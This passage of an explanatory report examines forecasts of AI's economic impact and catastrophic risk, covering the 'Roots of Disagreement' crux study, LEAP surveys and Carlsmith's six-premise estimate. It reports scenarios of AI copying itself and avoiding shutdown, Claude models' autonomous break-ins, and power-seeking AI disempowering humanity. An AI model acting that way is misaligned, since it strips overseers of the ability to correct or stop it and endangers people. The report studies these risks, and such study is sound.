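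The 14 published forecasts collected in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) give him some support. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, and they assume very different AI. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks and that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years. AI would therefore change only 4.6 percent of all tasks (0.20 × 0.23), raising productivity by at most 0.71 percent over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached growth of 18 percent a year by assuming that AI could do all work within 20 years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also contrasts Acemoglu with Korinek, and the first of the three questions it uses to explain the gap is which jobs AI can automate.

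But the published forecasts also contain a disagreement about economics. In a model from Epoch AI, the world economy grows by 12 percent a year once AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, compared with about 3 percent recently. Scaling up Acemoglu's result to the same share of tasks gives:

0.71 × 40 / 4.6 ≈ 6.2 percent over ten years, or about 0.6 percent a year

With the same share of work automated, one approach forecasts about nine percentage points of extra annual growth and the other about half a point. The comparison is rough because Acemoglu's method is meant for much smaller changes. Even so, a gap this large is hard to attribute to different views of AI, since both calculations assume the same amount of automation. Acemoglu's 23 percent is also partly an economic assumption, because it depends on whether automating a task is profitable as well as whether AI can do it.

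### How to split disagreement into parts

Published forecasts come from people who chose their own assumptions. Karger and colleagues could test Cunningham's claim more directly because their respondents all answered questions about the same scenarios. They used a variance decomposition, which divides the variance in a set of numbers among its causes. Variance measures how spread out the numbers are, using their average squared distance from the mean.

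Suppose Dana and Eli forecast growth, and AI progress is either rapid or not. Both expect 2 percent growth if progress isn't rapid. In either scenario, each thinks growth could easily be a percentage point higher or lower than their best guess, which we can express as a variance of 1.

They might disagree only about capability. Dana gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance and Eli gives it 10 percent, but both expect it to bring 6 percent growth. Their overall forecasts are:

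Dana: 0.30 × 6 + 0.70 × 2 = 3.2 percent

Eli: 0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 2 = 2.4 percent

Or they might disagree only about effects. Both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance, but Dana expects it to bring 8 percent growth and Eli expects 4 percent:

Dana: 0.20 × 8 + 0.80 × 2 = 3.2 percent

Eli: 0.20 × 4 + 0.80 × 2 = 2.4 percent

Their overall forecasts are the same as before, so nobody could tell from these alone what Dana and Eli disagree about. The decomposition separates the two possibilities by pooling everything that both people think might happen and splitting the variance of the pool into four parts:

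1. **Uncertainty within a scenario.** Each person is unsure what growth would be even if they knew how AI had progressed. This contributes 1, as assumed above.
2. **Disagreement about effects.** When Dana expects 8 percent and Eli 4 percent, each is 2 points from their average of 6. The square of 2 is 4, and rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, so this contributes 0.20 × 4 = 0.80.
3. **Uncertainty about the scenario.** Each person is unsure whether progress will be rapid, and the two scenarios have different growth rates. If Dana gives rapid progress 30 percent and the growth rates are 4 points apart, her share is 0.30 × 0.70 × 4² = 3.36. Eli's is 0.10 × 0.90 × 4² = 1.44, and the average is 2.40.
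4. **Disagreement about capability.** When Dana and Eli give rapid progress different chances, their expected growth rates of 3.2 and 2.4 are each 0.4 from the average. This contributes 0.4² = 0.16.

| Source of variance | They disagree only about capability | They disagree only about effects |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 1.00 (28%) | 1.00 (23%) |
| Disagreement about effects | 0 | 0.80 (18%) |
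| Uncertainty about the scenario | 2.40 (67%) | 2.56 (59%) |
| Disagreement about capability | 0.16 (4%) | 0 |
| Total | 3.56 | 4.36 |

Dana thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Eli does, but this difference accounts for only 4 percent of the variance. A small percentage is therefore normal for disagreement about capability and doesn't mean that people agree.

The method also weights the two kinds of disagreement differently. Dana's and Eli's overall forecasts differ by 0.8 points in both cases, but the decomposition counts their disagreement as 0.80 when it concerns effects and 0.16 when it concerns capability. Disagreement about the effects of an unlikely scenario counts heavily, even though it hardly changes anyone's overall forecast.

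### What the economists disagreed about

Karger and colleagues asked for a range of possible growth rates only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. They therefore merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario and inferred its forecasts from the overall and rapid-scenario ones. The table shows the results for economists.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
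|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about capability | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for only 16.4 percent of the variance in forecasts of growth up to 2030, and nearly all of that disagreement is about AI's effects rather than its capabilities. AI experts and superforecasters showed the same pattern. Karger and colleagues concluded, contrary to Cunningham, that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

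### Is 0.3 percent a fair measure?

Economists disagreed a good deal about how far AI would advance. A quarter gave slow progress a 16.8 percent chance or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. For rapid progress, those figures were 6.7 and 20 percent.

With two scenarios, the variance due to disagreement about capability is:

(gap in growth between the scenarios)² × variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress

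From the published results, we can infer that the gap is about 1 percentage point and that the economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 8 points. Multiplying the squares of these two numbers gives 1² × 0.08² = 0.0064, which is 0.3 percent of the total variance of about 2.23.

The 0.3 percent share is so small mainly because economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth much. If they all agreed that it would add 10 points to growth, the same spread of probabilities would contribute 10² × 0.08² = 0.64, more than the 0.36 that disagreement about effects contributes now. The share is therefore a reasonable measure of how much disagreement about capability affects these economists' growth forecasts, but a poor measure of the disagreement itself.

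Merging slow and moderate progress makes capability's 0.3 percent share of the variance too low, because an economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress are treated as disagreeing about the effects of the merged scenario. Suppose one economist gives slow progress a 17 percent chance and another gives it 60 percent, and that growth is 2.0 percent if progress is slow and 2.6 percent if it is moderate. Ignoring rapid progress, their expected growth rates differ by 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.26 points. If half of the economists resembled the first and half the second, the variance would be 0.13², or about 0.017, which is less than 1 percent of the total. Correcting for the merger might therefore raise capability's share from 0.3 to about 1 percent, still far below the share for effects.

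A less obvious problem is that the first growth forecast runs from the beginning of 2025 to the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. A breakthrough in the summer of 2030 could make the rapid scenario come true without affecting the growth figure. This gives respondents a good reason to forecast similar growth in every scenario, whatever they think powerful AI would eventually do.

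The forecasts for 2045–49 leave plenty of time for AI to have an effect, but the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists could agree about AI in 2030 and expect very different AI in 2045. The decomposition would count their disagreement as one about effects, although it is about capability. The 39.7 percent for the labour force in 2050 is therefore weaker evidence against Cunningham than it seems.

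Karger and colleagues also had to leave out answers that contradicted one another. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance and expects it to bring 8 percent growth, but is 90 percent sure that growth will stay below 4 percent. No forecast for the merged scenario could make these answers consistent. Between 11 and 21 percent of economists' answers were inconsistent in this way, depending on the question. This mistake is easiest to make for people who think rapid progress is fairly likely and would have large effects. The decomposition may therefore have excluded some of the people whose forecasts depend most on capability.

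The researchers also capped growth forecasts at 10 percent to stop a few very high numbers from dominating the results. The cap probably made little difference for the economists, since nine-tenths of their pooled forecast for 2045–49 lay below 8.4 percent even in the rapid scenario. It matters more for AI experts, some of whom forecast growth well above 10 percent. A cap hides disagreement about effects, but it also narrows the gap between scenarios, which reduces the weight of disagreement about capability.

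Finally, as with LEAP's scenarios, respondents may have interpreted "rapid" differently, and it also had no upper limit. An economist who imagined brilliant software and clumsy robots would probably forecast less growth than one who imagined both working perfectly. Karger and colleagues accept that such differences would weaken their case against Cunningham, but they think the effect was small because the respondents who explained how they had departed from the scenarios mostly departed in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental work than in robotics. This supports their view, though respondents may not have written down everything they assumed.

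Most of these problems make disagreement about capability look smaller than it is. None seems large enough to overturn the result for growth up to 2030, and other evidence supports that result. In February 2026, LEAP gave a shorter version of the survey to its own panel. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the original survey, but the median forecast for overall growth up to 2030 was 2.5 percent in both. The panels had different members, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that economists could come to see rapid AI progress as much more likely without changing their growth forecasts.

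Cunningham may still be right about the published forecasts, because the most extreme forecasters assumed AI that few of the surveyed economists expected by 2030. His claim is harder to reconcile with his later paper, *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026), which says that if computers could do everything people can, "things would go bananas". The median economist forecasts growth of 3.5 percent in a world where AI outperforms people at most tasks. The difference between "most" and "everything" may explain part of this gap, since the few tasks that still need people could hold back the rest of the economy. The remaining gap is a disagreement about economics.

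### What would follow if AI research sped up?

A small pilot study from August 2025 found a similar pattern for more extreme outcomes. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience forecasting AI, whom they called experts, and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. They then asked what would happen to society if it did.

They defined "three times as fast" in terms of effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of AI methods. If developers use twice as much computing power and better methods halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute quadruples. Progress would count as three times as fast if, before 2029, effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

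The experts gave this a median chance of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. Both groups then estimated it again, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' estimate rose only to 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. Most of their disagreement about speed disappeared once both groups assumed this one ability. Supposing a high score on a test with day-long research tasks made little difference, partly because many participants already expected AI to achieve it by 2027.

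The disagreement about consequences was much larger. METR asked about four extreme events, chosen as signs of explosive growth or serious instability. They included world energy use doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent.

This gap remained when both groups supposed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. If every estimate doubled, for example, an expert's would go from 18 to 36 percent and a superforecaster's from 0.5 to 1 percent. The superforecasters pointed to technical and physical barriers, and expected people to step in before a disaster.

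Part of the gap may still come from different assumptions about capability. The experts generally took a threefold speedup to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. So the two groups were partly forecasting the effects of AI with different capabilities. The economists may also have had different capabilities in mind when they read the word "rapid". A clearer study would have specified both the speed of progress and what AI could do at the end of it.

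Only 18 people participated, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so another group could easily have produced different medians. METR also warned that the experts did not represent AI experts in general. But the experts' lowest median was more than 36 times the superforecasters' highest, a gap that seems too large to attribute to chance in choosing participants.

### Timelines and impact in LEAP's eighth wave

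In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its much larger panel separate questions about the arrival of AGI, the size of AI's impact and whether that impact would be good. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The question about AGI's arrival defined AGI as a commercial AI system that could outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the same article gives a different definition, which requires AI to outperform the best human on the vast majority of such tasks.

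The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert expected it by 2050. The article's heading combines these answers into a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, but 2050 is a conditional forecast. The overall chance of AGI by then is only about 40 percent:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

Experts also gave a 75 percent chance that AGI would arrive by 2065 if it arrived before 2100, which implies a 60 percent chance overall. Their overall chance would therefore pass 50 percent in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but using the overall chance moves the 50 percent date by several years.

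LEAP used the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale to measure the size of AI's impact. Level 7 is for a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as great as the rise of humans. For 2040, experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10.

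Experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, but only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25). They seem to think that AI could transform society without meeting LEAP's strict definition of AGI. Some may also have been more generous with a loosely worded scale than with an exact definition. Using the AGI date to estimate when experts expected AI to transform society would probably give too late a date.

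Superforecasters expected faster technical progress than experts did. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. The superforecasters expected AGI in 2047 if it came before 2100. But among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters expected slightly less impact on average, at 7.89 on the scale compared with 8.06 for experts. Both groups had raised their impact estimates since 2025, and superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much.

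AI nearly reached one of these recent capability forecasts before the survey had closed. Experts expected that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI could complete with 80 percent success would be one that takes a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The scale measures how much AI will matter, but not whether its effects will be good. Among experts, 57.5 percent expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public. But 68.4 percent of experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

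In its next two waves, LEAP asked about specific harms and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Panellists forecast many of the risks separately under different AI scenarios, which let the institute partly identify how much of the danger came from rapid progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible benefits of rapid progress. These forecasts are compatible because the same powerful AI could both cause a disaster and cure diseases.

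## What happened when sceptics and worried experts looked for the source of their disagreement?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk to debate it. The first time was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion from June to October 2022. The tournament rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

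Hardly anyone was persuaded. The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was still about eight times that of the superforecasters. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, the median estimate was 12 percent among experts and 2.13 percent among superforecasters. The experts were also more worried about other dangers, such as nuclear war, but the gap was much wider for AI. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

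Some readers blamed the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. The institute designed its second attempt partly to test this.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. It ran through April and May 2023. The journal Risk Analysis later published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

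The project had 22 participants. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated in an online forum and, every two weeks, in one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view.

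The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI ruled over billions of living people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to such futures, so a lower forecast did not always mean less worry.

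The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six were responding more to the news than to the sceptics, since they credited the growing attention that governments and the public were paying to AI risk that spring, just after the release of GPT-4.

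Each side could state most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. When the sceptics listed the concerned group's best arguments, they left out the first one on that group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics argued the reverse, that many things must go wrong for everyone to die. Each side thought the other had to prove an extraordinary claim, because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

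The project tested the case for worry better than the case against it. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind, while the concerned group had no equivalent reading or specialists on the sceptical side. Another reader took the sceptics' lack of movement as a very strong sign that the arguments for worry are not good enough. It does count against those arguments, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved much sooner. In one large forecasting competition, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and nobody has shown that the same skill works over 77 years.

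Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. Another 24 percent said that nobody had, and about 41 percent said it was complicated.

### How to score a crux

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. They chose 33 to forecast in about ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

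A good crux is a question whose answer a person expects to change their forecast a lot. The score weights each possible change by its probability, so a shocking event that is almost impossible scores low, as does a likely event that would change nobody's mind.

One question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A concerned participant with the alias Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 percent and the chance of such a finding at 31.5 percent. Yael's estimate would rise by 7.6 points, to 30.5 percent, if METR found these abilities, and fall by 3.5 points, to 19.4 percent, if it didn't. The expected move is:

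0.315 × 7.6 + 0.685 × 3.5 ≈ 4.8 points

A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.20 percent and the chance of the finding at 15 percent. Blake would raise the risk estimate to 0.22 percent after a yes and lower it to 0.196 percent after a no, an expected move of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The researchers' actual scores use logarithms, so a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for more than one from 15 to 18 percent. Without logarithms, hardly any question would score as important for a sceptic.

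A second score measures whether an answer would bring two people together. Blake and Yael start 22.7 points apart. They would be about 30.3 points apart after a yes and 19.2 after a no. The researchers combined the two people's views into a single probability of yes, 22 percent, which gives:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

So learning the answer should narrow the gap by about one point, or 5 percent. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the figure is 5.35 percent. This was one of the best results for any question. If METR did find the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before. The expected narrowing comes from the likelier case, in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

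### What would change each side's mind

The table gives median answers for six of the questions. For comparison, the concerned group's median risk estimate at the start was 25 percent and the sceptics' was 0.1 percent.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
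| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| The US economy has grown by at least 4% a year since 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

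Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, each group's best crux was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The concerned group would become far less worried if well-known alignment researchers did, but the median sceptic's view would not change at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw experts changing their minds mainly as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Participants evidently expected good evidence to convince the people whose reasoning they already trusted.

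The groups' other top cruxes also differed. The concerned group's were progress in alignment and war between major powers. The sceptics' were weapons able to kill everyone and AI seeking power in the real world, for example by swinging an election without anyone telling it to. Many arguments about AI concern developments that would not change the view of the median person in either group, such as faster American economic growth, popular apps written entirely by AI, or a law requiring tests before release.

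Events before 2030 may still matter a good deal. The scoring makes large expected moves impossible for a sceptic, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would contradict themselves if they saw more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent. The researchers also asked about one event at a time, and five alarming events together might move a sceptic much further than the separate answers suggest.

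The forecasts were also unstable. In one hypothetical case, AI had caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median risk estimate for that case was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on it, but 17 percent when they spent about an hour on nearly the same question. The disasters therefore raised their estimate of the risk the first way and lowered it the second. With only 11 people in each group, the exact ranking of most questions means little.

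### Is the dispute about timing?

Both groups thought very capable AI would probably come this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

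The sceptics had several reasons to expect such a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as happened with driving. Robots might improve much more slowly than software. The median sceptic also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent among the concerned. These are mostly doubts about takeoff speed and diffusion, and a person can hold them while expecting AI to become extremely capable.

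At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10, in each case because of AI. These are the median estimates, which need not add up to 100 percent:

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
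|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The median sceptic put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI within a thousand years at about 30 percent, not far from the concerned group's 40 percent. Several sceptics objected to being thought unworried, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Timing explains a good deal of the disagreement about severe harm, but it can't explain all of the disagreement about extinction. The thousand-year question changed two things at once, by allowing more time and by counting disasters that people survive. On extinction by 2100, the medians were far apart, and the size of the gap depended on the cause:

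| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone on purpose | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI kills everyone without meaning to | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to kill everyone | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The concerned group's estimate for deliberate killing by AI was 600 times the sceptics', but its estimate for misuse was only about 17 times theirs. So the groups differed most over misalignment. Sceptics agreed that an AI could have dangerous goals, but saw no good reason to think such goals were much more likely than harmless ones. They also thought that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI.

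Faster progress would not have settled the disagreement either. The concerned group gave a median chance of 43 percent that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. Every sceptic's answer was lower than every concerned participant's. But when asked to suppose that such growth had happened, ten participants thought it would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. The concerned group itself split six to five. Some participants thought an AI that could do so much useful work must be fairly controllable, while others thought an AI that powerful would soon be dangerous.

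### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 tournament questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, these questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

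The experts' forecasts about AI seem to have been less wrong than the superforecasters'. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI outcomes that came about, while experts gave 24.6 percent. In the same tournament, superforecasters predicted 2035 as the year an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and experts predicted 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

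People who already expected rapid progress did better on a later set of questions. Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would change during 2025. The respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

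| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
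| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but they expected about half the revenue that the companies achieved and more than three times the actual level of public concern. The revenue error arose partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was months out of date. Epoch AI thinks the better figure was about $6.4 billion, but even someone who started there and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

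Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was too small to be meaningful. Some people expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but human-level AI to take decades, because they don't think the benchmarks measure what matters. A correct forecast of the scores can't show that these people are wrong.

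It shows even less about the risk of catastrophe. Evidence favours one view over another only if the two views led people to expect different things, and the sceptics of 2023 already gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance by 2100. Suppose a sceptic put the total risk at 0.12 percent and thought that a catastrophe required powerful AI. Learning that powerful AI was certain to arrive by 2100 would, by itself, raise the estimate only to:

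0.12 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13 percent

When advanced AI arrives could matter more. Some sceptics were reassured mainly by their belief that 2100 was too soon, and one of them said he would see the risk very differently if the question covered the next few centuries. AI's faster progress since then gives these sceptics good reason to raise their estimates. It gives much less reason to those who thought that killing everyone would be difficult, or that there was no evidence AI would want to. The worried experts also forecast AI benchmark results with smaller errors, which shows that they understood the pace of progress better but not whether they are right about AI's goals.

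### The cruxes that were due by 2030

AI has already settled one of the cruxes, which was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, was proved with AI in November 2026, though the rules require a panel of researchers to confirm that AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

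This was a huge advance in capability, and in 2023 the sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did. But neither group expected it to change the risk much. The sceptics' median risk estimate was 0.12 percent if AI solved such a mathematical problem and 0.10 percent if it didn't. The concerned group's median was lower if AI succeeded, at 20 percent compared with about 24 percent. That difference may be noise, since participants spent about ten minutes on the question, but it doesn't support the idea that solving such a problem should alarm people who weren't worried before.

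Another question, one of the more informative for sceptics, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it had sought power. Autonomous hacking counts as seeking power under the question's terms, so the break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models might partly settle it, although people had told Claude to hack what it was supposed to believe was a simulation. For the answer to be yes, Anthropic must also have tried to disable or destroy a model because of the break-ins.

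Some of the other cruxes can't be settled early. The sceptics' best one, for example, depends on a new survey of superforecasters in 2030.

The METR question is the most likely to matter to both sides. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. In October 2026 METR still judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe mainly because their capabilities were limited, which suggests the answer was not yet yes. However, people may not agree on what counts as a yes. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader asked whether it would be enough for an AI to start new copies of itself whenever someone shut one down, or if it would have to break into secure private computing centres, which is much harder. The rules leave the standard to whichever group runs the tests.

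## Does splitting an argument into steps give a better estimate?

Some researchers write out the whole argument as a chain of steps instead of looking for single cruxes. They give each step a probability and multiply these to get an overall estimate. That estimate may be no more accurate than a direct guess, because the way someone splits an argument can raise or lower it.

### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

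People often commit the conjunction fallacy: they rate a specific event as more likely than the general one that includes it when the added detail makes a better story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda, and the detail about feminism improved the fit.

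Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. To rule this out, the two psychologists changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of the students who saw this version, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Training helped, but 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake in a similar test.

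Professional forecasters made a similar error. At a conference in Istanbul in July 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, and their average was 0.47 percent. Adding the invasion made the second event less probable, but it also gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension. AI Impacts' respondents may have reacted the same way when they gave a higher probability to a disaster caused by loss of control than to an AI disaster in general.

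The bare claim that AI will kill everyone may therefore seem less convincing than a story in which an AI company automates its research, its model hides its aims, and the model then releases a virus. The same is true of reassuring stories, such as one in which an early accident frightens governments into passing strict laws just in time. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios were useful for showing that something could happen, but could be highly misleading about how likely it was. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps guards against this error, because the product can't be higher than the probability of any one step.

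### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk* is the fullest example of the method applied to AI. It considers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have. The systems in question outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith gave the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones were:

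1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost: 65 percent.
2. They have strong incentives to do so: 80 percent.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to use: 40 percent.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent.
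6. The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had: 95 percent.

Multiplying them gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent

Carlsmith made that estimate in April 2021. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. Even certainty about the first premise would have raised the total only to 7.9 percent, so he must also have changed his mind about a later premise or about disasters that don't fit the list.

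He warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. Small changes in the premises' probabilities can change their product a lot. The total falls to 1.6 percent if we lower every probability by ten points and rises to 12.7 percent if we raise each by ten points, stopping at 100.

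### Where the reviewers disagreed

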